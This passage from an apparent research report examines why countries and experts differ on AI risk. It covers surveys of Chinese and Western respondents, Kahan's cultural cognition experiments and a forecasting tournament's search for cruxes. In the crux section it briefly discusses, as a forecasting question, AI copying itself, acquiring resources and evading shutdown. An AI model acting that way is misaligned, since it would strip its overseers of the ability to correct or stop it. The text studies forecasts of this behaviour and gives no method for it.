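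Some of these people may have thought the risk small or manageable, since 69 percent of respondents believed that strong AI and humans could live together in harmony. Others may have thought the gains justified a serious risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent could give the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

Zeng and Sun rely on an invalid comparison when they conclude that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than experts abroad did, which would contradict the AI Impacts surveys described above. They compared the share of their respondents (89 percent) who picked any date, including the option "after 2120", with the year (2109) by which the typical AI expert in an international survey gave human-level AI a 90 percent chance of existing. The most popular single answer in China was 2050, close to the 2044 that Chinese-educated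 researchers gave in 2016.

The error grew when others repeated it. Corvino and Li (2024) write in the *China Brief* article *Survey* that around 90 percent of those respondents believed strong AI would appear only after 2120. A reader would conclude that Chinese experts are extreme sceptics.

The article's own survey is more informative. In April 2024, 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious, answered questions adapted from American polls. Half agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. In a similar American poll, 67 percent of adults thought this at least moderately likely. Only 17 percent of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 44 percent of Americans in another poll called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. Eighty percent of the students expected AI to do more good than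 harm.

These students are optimistic but expect less from AI than Americans do, the opposite of the pattern among conference researchers. The questions were worded differently between countries, and agreeing that something will happen is a stronger commitment than calling it moderately likely. The students also gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have discouraged frank answers, though questions about machine intelligence are not very sensitive.

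According to a figure quoted by The Elders, 79 percent of Chinese respondents wanted AI development to pause, but only 35 percent of the students supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems. In another Chinese survey that Corvino and Li cite, 27 percent supported pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6 percent supported pausing all large models. The 79 percent figure may come from a very different question or sample, but it looks like a poor guide to Chinese opinion.

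Translation also makes forecasts harder to compare. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that Chinese writers who use the usual term for artificial general intelligence generally mean broadly capable AI, without the English term's suggestion of humanlike thinking. A Chinese respondent with this looser meaning in mind could reasonably give an earlier date. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* documents leading Chinese scientists' public criticism of language models as the route to general AI, though scientists who doubt that route could still expect another to succeed.

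### Experts without a regional breakdown

Most other expert surveys don't report results by country. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. About 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry. Roughly 300 respondents worked in China, enough to estimate a percentage there to within about 6 points, but the paper doesn't report their results separately. The only country it compared with the rest of the sample was the UK, where researchers' answers did not differ substantially. The questionnaire was only in English.

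O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts surveys on principle. They think asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having special access to the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The inconsistent answers about tasks and jobs support the first point. But asking people what worries them most only ranks the risks, as YouGov's list of possible causes of extinction does, so it can't replace asking for probabilities. Even an inaccurate forecast can help explain disagreement between regions if it reflects what people believe.

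Specialists in AI risk are an even less international group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgments of 272 experts. Of the 211 who gave a region, 79 percent named North America or Europe, while 17 people named Asia, 3 named Latin America and the Caribbean, and 2 named Africa. Any consensus on such a panel therefore largely reflects the views of Western experts.

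More recent forecasts don't show regional differences either, because each method gives a single estimate that isn't broken down by region. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power now put artificial general intelligence in the 2030s. Grace and colleagues note that the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

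Nationality may explain only a small part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of it to different definitions, but add that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. An adversarial collaboration on AI risk has tried to find out why.

People can agree about everything AI does today and still disagree about what it will do in 2030. Suppose the publics of two countries describe current models the same way, but one expects progress to continue at its recent pace and the other expects it to slow. Showing them the latest model wouldn't settle their disagreement, and a poll about current products wouldn't reveal it.

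### Experts and publics compared

Regional differences among AI researchers are mostly similar to those among the public. Researchers from Asia expect powerful AI sooner, and the Chinese and Southeast Asian publics expect AI to change their lives more. Researchers from Asia, like the public there, also expect better outcomes. This similarity in expected outcomes matters more for explaining who likes AI, because timing alone can't turn approval into disapproval.

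Researchers' timelines match public attitudes less well in Europe. European researchers' 2016 forecasts for HLMI fell between those of the Asian and North American groups, while the European and American publics are both fairly pessimistic. The Chinese students also depart from the pattern, since they share the public's optimism but not the researchers' short timelines.

Researchers everywhere are also more positive than many publics. In the table of outcomes, even the North American group gave good outcomes more probability than bad ones. O'Donovan and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the British public in a 2023 survey. Both groups picked disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime as their top three harms. They disagreed mainly about benefits, as Germans and Chinese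 seemed to in some of the earlier studies.

### Which forecasts have held up

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has not arrived, so nobody can check the main forecasts yet. But expert opinion has moved much closer to the Asian group's 2016 forecast, which put HLMI in 2046. The North American group's forecast that year was 2090, and the whole sample's forecast in 2023 was 2047. The share of respondents with first degrees from Asia rose only from 32 to 39 percent, too little to explain the shift.

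Early events didn't clearly favor the faster forecasts. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 respondents as a whole expected about four of the survey's smaller milestones by January 2022. Two happened, which is within the margin of error. AI beat top poker players in 2019, about two years ahead of the forecast, and mastered a standard set of Atari games in 2020, more than thirteen years ahead.

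Since then, progress in mathematics has been far faster than the respondents expected. In 2016 they forecast that AI would take until 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparable contest for school students. This supports short timelines in general, but it supports the Asian group's forecasts only because they were shorter, since Grace and colleagues didn't publish the mathematics forecasts by region.

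The forecasts for jobs are easier to compare but harder to score. The Asian group expected machines to be able to replace retail salespeople by 2026, ten years before the North American date. The question was about feasibility, so the fact that shops still employ salespeople doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. For AI research, the European date was 2096, the Asian date 2125 and the North American date 2140. If the forecasts that put artificial general intelligence in the 2030s are right, all three dates are much too late.

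Accurate forecasts from one region wouldn't prove that its researchers understand AI better. If people from Asia tend to give early dates for any technology, fast progress will make them look well informed, just as a decade of slow progress would have done for the North Americans.

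## Cultural worldviews and the perception of risk

AI researchers who read the same papers and publish at the same conferences still give very different forecasts, so something other than information must affect what they expect. One influence may be their idea of a good society. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people tend to believe in dangers when doing so supports the social order they favor. If that holds for AI, some of the disagreement surveys find in forecasts comes from disagreement about values.

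### Group and grid

Mary Douglas classified ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another instead of competing and fending for themselves. "Grid" is how much rank, sex, age or family decides what a person may do. As Dan Kahan explains the theory in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, a community that thinks an activity is dangerous can restrict it and blame the people who do it. Beliefs about danger therefore help some ways of life and threaten others, and the theory holds that people drift toward the beliefs that help their own.

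Industrial pollution is the standard example of how worldviews shape the perception of risk. People who value competition can be expected to doubt that industry does much harm, because admitting it would justify restrictions on commerce. People who value hierarchy can be expected to doubt it too, because they hear the claim as an accusation against those in charge. People who value equality and solidarity already see industry as a source of injustice, so they find the harm easy to believe.

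The theory is about which risks people fear, not how fearful they are in general. Kahan's example is a rancher who dismisses warnings about methane from his cattle but thinks that social deviance will end in disaster. It isn't obvious what the theory predicts for AI, because egalitarians might fear AI as a tool of rich companies and hierarchists might fear it as a threat to established authority.

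### How researchers measure worldviews

In the early 1990s Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, built a separate scale for each worldview from surveys in San Francisco and Oakland. A person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case the theory could not be used to predict which risks that person would believe in. Kahan and his collaborators replaced these scales with two continuous ones, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. People say how far they agree with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". The short version has six statements per scale, three favoring each end, so a habit of agreeing with everything mostly cancels out.

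A worldview in this sense differs from a value weight, because a hierarchist and an egalitarian may dread a nuclear accident equally and still disagree about how likely one is. Kahan calls the tendency behind such disagreements cultural cognition.

### Why values might affect beliefs

Kahan's main explanation is that people have a social incentive to believe what their group believes, even though the public as a whole would do better with accurate beliefs. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues about it can damage that person's relationships with them. Kahan calls forming beliefs to fit one's group identity-protective cognition, and thinks it is mostly unconscious.

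White men rate most risks lower than women and minorities do. In a survey of 1,800 Americans, Kahan and his collaborators found that the racial and gender differences in concern about the environment disappeared once they took worldviews into account. The differences were due to white men with hierarchical views, who have the most status to lose if the public blames industry. However, a survey can't show that people's worldviews came before their perceptions of risk.

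An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, gives stronger evidence that cultural worldviews affect how people perceive risk. About 80 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the technology. The researchers gave some participants a balanced account of its risks and benefits and gave the others no information. They then used a statistical model to estimate the views of typical hierarchical individualists and typical egalitarian communitarians. Among participants given no information, an estimated 61 percent of each group thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read the account, an estimated 86 percent of hierarchical individualists thought so, compared with 23 percent of egalitarian communitarians.

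People who already knew about nanotechnology liked it more, but learning about it may not be the reason. They were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, the internet and guns, and knowing about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. They tended to be hierarchical individualists, who were more likely both to read about a new technology and to like it. In many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more excited about it, perhaps for the same reason, so telling others more about AI might not make them excited. Where few people have heard of AI, as in India, public opinion could divide as people learn about it.

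People also seem to judge experts by whether they agree with them. In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed 1,500 Americans a fictional scientist's photograph, impressive credentials and views, and asked whether he was a trustworthy expert. When he described climate change as a serious danger, egalitarian communitarians were more likely than hierarchical individualists to say yes, by more than 60 percentage points. When the same man called the evidence uncertain, hierarchical individualists were more likely to consider him a trustworthy expert.

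Education doesn't seem to reduce this cultural division. Kahan and several colleagues tested the science knowledge and numeracy of 1,540 Americans for a 2012 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried about climate change on average, but the gap in worry between the two cultural groups was widest among those with the highest scores.

### The same evidence with a different remedy

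*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, a working paper by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, reports one of the few experiments to cover two countries, with about 1,500 participants each in the United States and England. Each participant first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for research into geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the environment on a large scale to offset warming. The third, a control, was about traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, which reported that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, and rated how valid the research was.

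Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical individualists to resist the article less after the geoengineering story, because the story presents climate change as a problem for human ingenuity to solve rather than a reason to blame industry. The table shows the gap in rated validity, in standard deviations, between a typical egalitarian communitarian and a typical hierarchical individualist, each one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales. The gaps are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

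| | Traffic lights | Emission limits | Geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| England | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In both countries the two groups disagreed less after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits. Disagreement was only slightly lower than after the traffic-light story, and Kahan and colleagues treat the geoengineering and traffic-light conditions as about equal. Hierarchical individualists who read about geoengineering found the research more convincing than those who read about emission limits, while egalitarian communitarians found it less convincing.

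People's beliefs about a danger may depend partly on the remedy they associate with it. If Americans hear about AI risk mostly from people who want to restrict companies, and Chinese people hear about it mostly as an engineering problem, the two publics might react differently to the same evidence.

### Values hidden in a forecast

This matters for any attempt to divide a gap between countries into forecasts and values. In the earlier Oaxaca-Blinder example, people in country B thought a harm was 3 points more likely than people in country A did. With B as the reference, this accounted for 3 of the 4.5 points between their opinions of AI, and weights for the rest. Now suppose that worldviews affect how likely people think the harm is:

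X = m + k·W

Here X is the perceived likelihood of the harm, W is a worldview score, and k is how much X rises with each point of W. If k is 0.5 and people in B score 4 points higher on W, worldviews account for 0.5 × 4 = 2 of the 3 points in X. The gap in opinion then divides as follows:

4.5 = 2 (beliefs due to worldviews) + 1 (other beliefs) + 1.5 (weights)

The ordinary decomposition attributes two thirds of the 4.5-point gap to beliefs, but 3.5 points would disappear if people in B had A's worldviews and A's weights. The ordinary figure describes a real disagreement between the two publics about how likely the harm is. It is a misleading guide to closing the gap, though, because someone who relied on it would try to do so with information, which the nanotechnology experiment suggests can widen the gap.

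The corrected calculation may exaggerate the role of values. People who come to believe that AI is dangerous may start to want a more active government, and then score as more communitarian. If so, part of k measures the effect of beliefs on worldviews.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to identify the premises behind 1,943 conclusions that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast drew about AI. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. On AI companions, by contrast, optimists and pessimists often differed over what counts as real human connection.

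Guests left their values unstated far more often than their forecasts, so the models had to infer 42.5 percent of the value judgments from the rest of the argument, compared with about 5 percent of the forecasts. Koçak and colleagues analyze only the reasoning that speakers express, and note that it may differ from the reasoning that led speakers to their opinions. A guest whose politics had shaped a forecast would still present it as a forecast, so the results don't show whether cultural cognition was involved.

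### Bias or different starting points

The results of some of these experiments can be explained without assuming bias. People who already think climate change is dangerous have a good reason to doubt a scientist who denies it, just as most people would doubt a doctor who denied that smoking is harmful.

Suppose good scientists are right 90 percent of the time, poor ones are right half the time, and a reader thinks a new scientist is equally likely to be good or poor. The scientist says that climate change is dangerous. If the reader already thought there was a 90 percent chance of this, they should expect a good scientist to say so 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and a poor one 50 percent of the time. The reader should now put the chance that this scientist is good at 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or 62 percent. A reader who gave the danger only a 10 percent chance should put it at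 26 percent. The two readers disagree sharply about the same scientist even though neither is protecting an identity.

If this is what happens, the disagreement about experts comes from earlier disagreement about facts, and a decomposition that attributes disagreement about risk to forecasts is closer to the truth. This explanation fits the nanotechnology experiment less well, because most people had no existing view of nanotechnology. But they did have views about technology and industry in general, and could reasonably have applied them.

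Kahan's strongest evidence for bias was an experiment on what he calls motivated numeracy. He and his colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results that was easy to misread. In one version, the table showed whether a skin cream worked, and people who were good with numbers usually read it correctly. In another, the same numbers showed whether a gun ban had reduced crime, and numerate people did much better when the correct answer suited their politics. This suggested that they used their ability mainly to escape unwelcome conclusions. Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Their finding counts against the claim that more numerate people are more biased, though it doesn't settle whether people are biased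 at all.

Survey answers may also overstate what people believe. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked Americans factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. When they offered small payments for correct answers, the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. Many people had apparently been cheering for their side. (Some may instead have thought harder, or guessed what the researchers considered correct.)

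Pollsters can't yet pay people for being right about AI in 2036, but they could pay for accurate forecasts about the coming year, such as whether the unemployment rate will rise, and see whether payment narrows the gap between two countries' answers. If it did, the unpaid answers about 2036 would also deserve less trust.

### The size of the effect

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected in the 1990s that worldviews explain only a few percent of the variation in how people perceive risks. Whether that is too little depends on what worldviews are supposed to explain. A correlation of 0.2 between worldview and concern corresponds to 4 percent of the variation. If two countries' average worldviews differed by a full standard deviation, a large gap, a correlation of that size would imply a difference in average concern of only a fifth of a standard deviation. On a yes-or-no question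 that splits the public evenly, that is about 8 percentage points.

The gap between China and the United States on the Ipsos question, 85 percent against 38 percent, equals about 1.3 standard deviations. If worldview had a correlation of 0.2 with the answers, the two countries would have to differ by nearly 7 standard deviations in worldview to produce that gap, which is far too much to be plausible.

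The effect can be much larger for climate change. In the geoengineering study, the two worldview scales explained 38 percent of the variation in concern about the climate. An American one standard deviation more hierarchical and more individualistic than average was about 1.2 standard deviations less concerned. With an effect that strong, a difference of about one standard deviation on both scales could account for the whole Ipsos gap. A 2016 meta-analysis by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues, covering 56 countries, found that values, worldviews and political orientation predicted belief in climate change better than education, sex or experience of extreme weather. How much of the Ipsos gap worldviews can explain therefore depends on whether they divide people over AI as strongly as they divide Americans over climate change, or only as much as they divide most people over most risks.

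Another objection, from Sander van der Linden's *A Conceptual Critique of the Cultural Cognition Thesis* (2015), is that the theory is circular. The worldview scales include questions about whether the government should limit people's choices for the good of society. Somebody who wants the government to restrict pollution is likely to say yes, so the scale may predict concern about pollution only because both reflect the same political opinion. This seems right about many of the surveys and is one reason to discount the 38 percent. The nanotechnology experiment is a partial answer, because the researchers predicted how people would divide over something they had no opinion about. But it can't show that culture caused the division, since a general distrust of business would predict the same one.

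### Outside the United States

Kahan developed the scales by interviewing Americans, and some of the statements make little sense elsewhere. He sees no reason to expect a Swede or a Brazilian to react as an American would to the statement that "criminals and welfare cheats get all the breaks". Critics had already found that Dake's older scales worked poorly in Swedish and Portuguese, and Kahan suspects that translating the newer ones directly would fail too. He thinks each country needs its own statements, and that the risks people fight over will also differ between countries. Guns, for instance, mean something different in England and in America.

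England was an easy test, because the researchers had to change only a few words, but the scales were still less reliable there. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements in a scale and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76 for hierarchy and 0.73 for individualism, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 in the United States. Worldviews also had less than half as much effect on concern about the climate in England as in the United States. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2020), a European study of attitudes to immigration, adopted Kahan's two dimensions because the usual American question about Republicans and Democrats doesn't fit European parties.

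The best evidence on whether the pattern holds across countries also concerns the climate. Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018) measured ideology and climate skepticism in 25 countries. The link between the two was stronger and more consistent in the United States than in the other 24 countries, and weak in most of those. So the results of the American experiments may reflect an unusually divided society, and we can't assume that worldviews affect beliefs about AI in other countries as they affect beliefs about the climate in the United States.

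Even a perfect set of scales would explain disagreement within countries rather than between them. In the geoengineering study, Americans were far more divided than the English, but the two countries' average levels of concern were almost the same. The study also can't show whether a difference in average worldviews would produce a difference in average concern, because Kahan and colleagues standardized the worldview scores within each country, setting both averages to zero. This suited their purpose by removing national differences in how people use the scale, but it also removed any real difference in average worldviews. Kahan presents cultural cognition as a theory of conflicts within a society, and regards research on differences between East and West as a separate subject.

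### Worldviews and AI in America

Few studies have measured worldviews and attitudes to AI in the same people. Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2023), in *What Governs Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers enrolled in an online master's program. Individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and skepticism about technology were all important predictors of attitudes to AI. Individualists were more positive about AI, which is consistent with cultural theory. Egalitarians also saw more benefits in it, although according to the theory they usually distrust the products of big industry.

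A defender of the theory can plausibly reply that AI hadn't yet acquired the meaning that nuclear power has, and that egalitarians may have been thinking of better access to doctors and teachers. But if the theory can explain either result after the fact, neither is much evidence for it.

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used latent class analysis, which groups people by their patterns of answers. They applied it to nine questions about AI that Pew asked American adults in August 2024, with 5,255 usable responses.

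| Group | Share | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about all six listed risks |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned", want more regulation |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with the most trust and excitement |

The Extreme Alarm group also rated speeding, drunk driving and four other road hazards as worse problems than any other group did. Rafe and colleagues take this as support for cultural theory, because it shows that people's fears about unrelated subjects are correlated. The pattern seems closer to evidence against the theory. Mary Douglas and Wildavsky thought that people who share a way of life fear some dangers and ignore others, as the rancher does. People alarmed by both AI and cyclists' safety may just be anxious, or may tend to choose the strongest answer offered.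 The survey didn't measure worldviews, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Age, sex, education, income, race, party and ideology together did little to predict which group a person belonged to (a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means no improvement over guessing from the groups' sizes). Republicans had 1.2 times Democrats' odds of being in the Extreme Alarm group rather than the Concerned Pragmatists, but liberals were also slightly more likely than conservatives to be in it. Party and ideology would have predicted much more if AI divided Americans the way climate change does.

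Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, analyzed 62 questions that 2,105 Americans answered in 2021 and found four "cultures" of belief, the largest of which included 1,217 people. One of the smaller cultures was more positive than the rest on nearly everything, and another was more negative. But the method derives these cultures from the answers about AI, so it would be circular, in the way van der Linden describes, to say that somebody dislikes AI because they belong to the culture that dislikes AI.

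### National value scores

Researchers who compare many countries usually have no worldview scores for individuals, so they use national scores. The most popular are Geert Hofstede's, which rate each country on dimensions such as individualism and uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity). The psychologist Shalom Schwartz produced an alternative set that contrasts, for example, personal autonomy with attachment to the group.

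Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, matched Hofstede's scores to 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months. The tweets came from 1.6 million users in 117 countries, though the researchers could match only about 700,000 users to a country with scores. People in individualist countries were more negative about ChatGPT. The researchers had expected them to be more positive, partly because of the American survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. A country 40 points more individualist on Hofstede's 100-point scale had about 27 percent higher odds of a negative tweet rather than a neutral one, and about 11 percent lower odds of a positive one. Countries that avoid uncertainty also produced fewer positive tweets, while acceptance of unequal power made no clear difference.

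Individualists within America can like AI more even though people in individualist countries like it less, because a pattern across countries need not hold among people within one country. Kahan's and Hofstede's scales also define individualism differently. An individualist on Kahan's scales wants the government to leave people alone, while an individualist country on Hofstede's is one where people have loose ties to their families and other groups. Individualist countries also tend to be rich, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues didn't adjust for national income in their models. Twitter users in early 2023 weren't representative of any country's public, and the Chinese government blocks the site. Still, the study's result matches the polls, in which people in rich Western countries are more pessimistic about AI.

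The effect of individualism among Americans cannot be applied to national scores. China scores lower on individualism than the United States, so applying it would predict that Chinese people like AI less than Americans do.

### What Chinese and Americans want from AI

Xiao Ge and colleagues at Stanford University asked more directly about values in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024). They started from the idea that European Americans tend to see themselves as independent of their surroundings and acting on them, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings. In two surveys about people's ideal AI, Chinese respondents placed less importance than European Americans on controlling AI and more on feeling connected with it. They were also more willing to accept AI that influences people. African Americans' answers resembled those of both groups.

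These preferences could explain part of the gap in net evaluation even if forecasts were the same. Someone who doesn't much mind sharing control with a machine will put a lower value weight on losing some of it. But Ge and colleagues didn't ask how likely people thought AI was to escape human control, so their surveys can't show whether people who care less about control also think they are less likely to lose it. Wanting to direct one's own household robot is also very different from having a view about superintelligence.

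No published study seems to have tested cultural cognition of AI risk across several countries. Such a study would need to write and check worldview statements separately in each country, and ask the people who respond to them to estimate how likely particular harms from AI are. Giving a random half of the respondents balanced information about AI would show whether the information divides people by worldview, as it did with nanotechnology.

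Until somebody does this, cultural cognition is a weak explanation for the gap between countries. It works through pressure from rival groups, and in 2024 Americans' concern about AI differed little by party. Perhaps nations can act as the rival groups, so that doubting AI seems disloyal in a country whose government promotes it as a national project. That would be a different theory from Kahan's, and it would not easily explain South Korea and Japan, where both governments promote AI but only one of the two publics is enthusiastic.

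## Experiments and structured debates that locate the source of disagreement

People's forecasts, worldviews and trust in institutions are correlated with their opinions of AI, but a correlation can't show how someone's opinion would change if one belief did. To find out, researchers have to change the belief or get people with opposing opinions to break their arguments into parts.

### Two months of argument

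In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were skeptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most were recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, or by people in the effective altruism movement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in full, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published their article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in 2025.

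The median skeptic initially put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, and the median concerned participant at 25 percent. For eight weeks they argued on an online forum and in one-on-one video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The medians ended at 0.12 and 20 percent. Little of that small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI after GPT-4's release.

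Misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the stalemate, because each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. It is also not unusual for such projects to leave people's beliefs unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on various subjects, about 34 percent said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said there had been no change, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Many of those scholars could at least run a study together and look at the result, but nobody can run a study now to observe what happens in 2100.

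### How to score a crux

The participants therefore looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The answer to a good crux is both important and uncertain. Someone might become much more worried if AI killed thousands of people in 2028, but if they are nearly sure that won't happen, they can't expect to learn much by waiting to see.

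Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two requirements in a score called the value of information. In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her forecast to 28 percent. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7 percent if it doesn't, since (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157.

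Their score for Alice matches the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a forecast p, with logarithms to base 10, entropy is

H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

It is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50 percent.

| | Chance of this | Alice's forecast | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | – | 20% | 0.2173 |
| AI copies itself and avoids shutdown | 35% | 28% | 0.2575 |
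| It doesn't | 65% | 15.7% | 0.1887 |

After 2030 Alice can expect an entropy of 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128, so the crux is worth 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045. That is about 2 percent of the value of learning whether the catastrophe happens, which would remove all her uncertainty and so be worth 0.2173.

That was a good score by the project's standards. Among questions with an answer by 2030, the best one for the median concerned participant was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk, which scored 2.4 percent. The best for the median skeptic was whether superforecasters would raise theirs, which scored 1.2 percent. Both questions were about whether people like the group's own members would change their minds. Group loyalty, as in cultural cognition, could explain this, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely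 that participants would take a change of mind among people they respect as a sign of important news. Some popular topics of public debate scored zero for the median member of both groups, including whether the US economy would grow by 4 percent a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

A crux can inform two people without bringing their views closer together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also scored how much each question would narrow the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant. The question that scored highest was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Here are the forecasts of a typical pair, identified by their project aliases.

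| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR concludes this | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR concludes this | 15% | 31.5% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the probabilities in the last row into a single probability of about 22 percent. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points (they report 21.5). On average, resolving the best crux they found would therefore narrow the 23-point disagreement by about 1 point, or 5 percent.

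Even that 5 percent depends on whose odds we use for METR finding these abilities. With Yael's 31.5 percent, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today, because Blake barely moves either way and Yael's current forecast is already the average of the forecasts Yael expects to hold after the result. With Blake's 15 percent, the expected gap is 20.9 points. The expected narrowing comes entirely from their disagreement about what METR will find. If METR does find these abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than they are now.

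### What was left

Most of the disagreement, then, was not about what participants expected to observe by 2030. The two groups also gave similar odds that powerful AI would arrive this century. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant 88 percent.

The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the skeptics expected this in 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being, the medians were much closer, at 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the skeptics. The two groups also differed over how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how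 well society would respond, which is a form of institutional trust. The difficulty of killing everyone was not the main source of disagreement, since the medians were still 32 percent and 1 percent on whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100.

Part of the remaining disagreement was about the burden of proof. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theory. Concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. People with such different starting points can continue to disagree even if they agree about all the evidence. Suppose both groups see something that is ten times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe than in a safe one. A skeptic who gave catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance should now give it about 1 in 100, while a concerned participant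 who gave it 20 percent should now give it 71 percent. Both have multiplied their odds by the same factor, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

A single probability also doesn't show why someone holds it. One skeptic may say 0.1 percent because she has strong grounds for thinking AI will be safe, and another because nobody has shown him that it won't be. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* proposes asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and against it. The first skeptic would report strong evidence against the risk, and the second would report little evidence either way, so his 0.1 percent depends on where he puts the burden of proof.

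Values seemed to matter little to the disagreement. Several skeptics thought their own forecasts were alarmingly high, and one wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. But the project was unlikely to find a conflict of values, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their differing probabilities and then scored every crux by its effect on those probabilities. Two people who both said 5 percent would have counted as agreeing even if one wanted to ban AI research and the other wanted to speed it up.

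### Sorting the premises of podcast guests

Policy preferences are easier to find in ordinary speech, which Koçak and colleagues used in their study of the Lex Fridman podcast. The first version of their paper sorted premises into four categories: definitional, factual, causal and moral. The September 2026 version separates forecasts from current facts and replaces moral premises with a broader category of value judgments.

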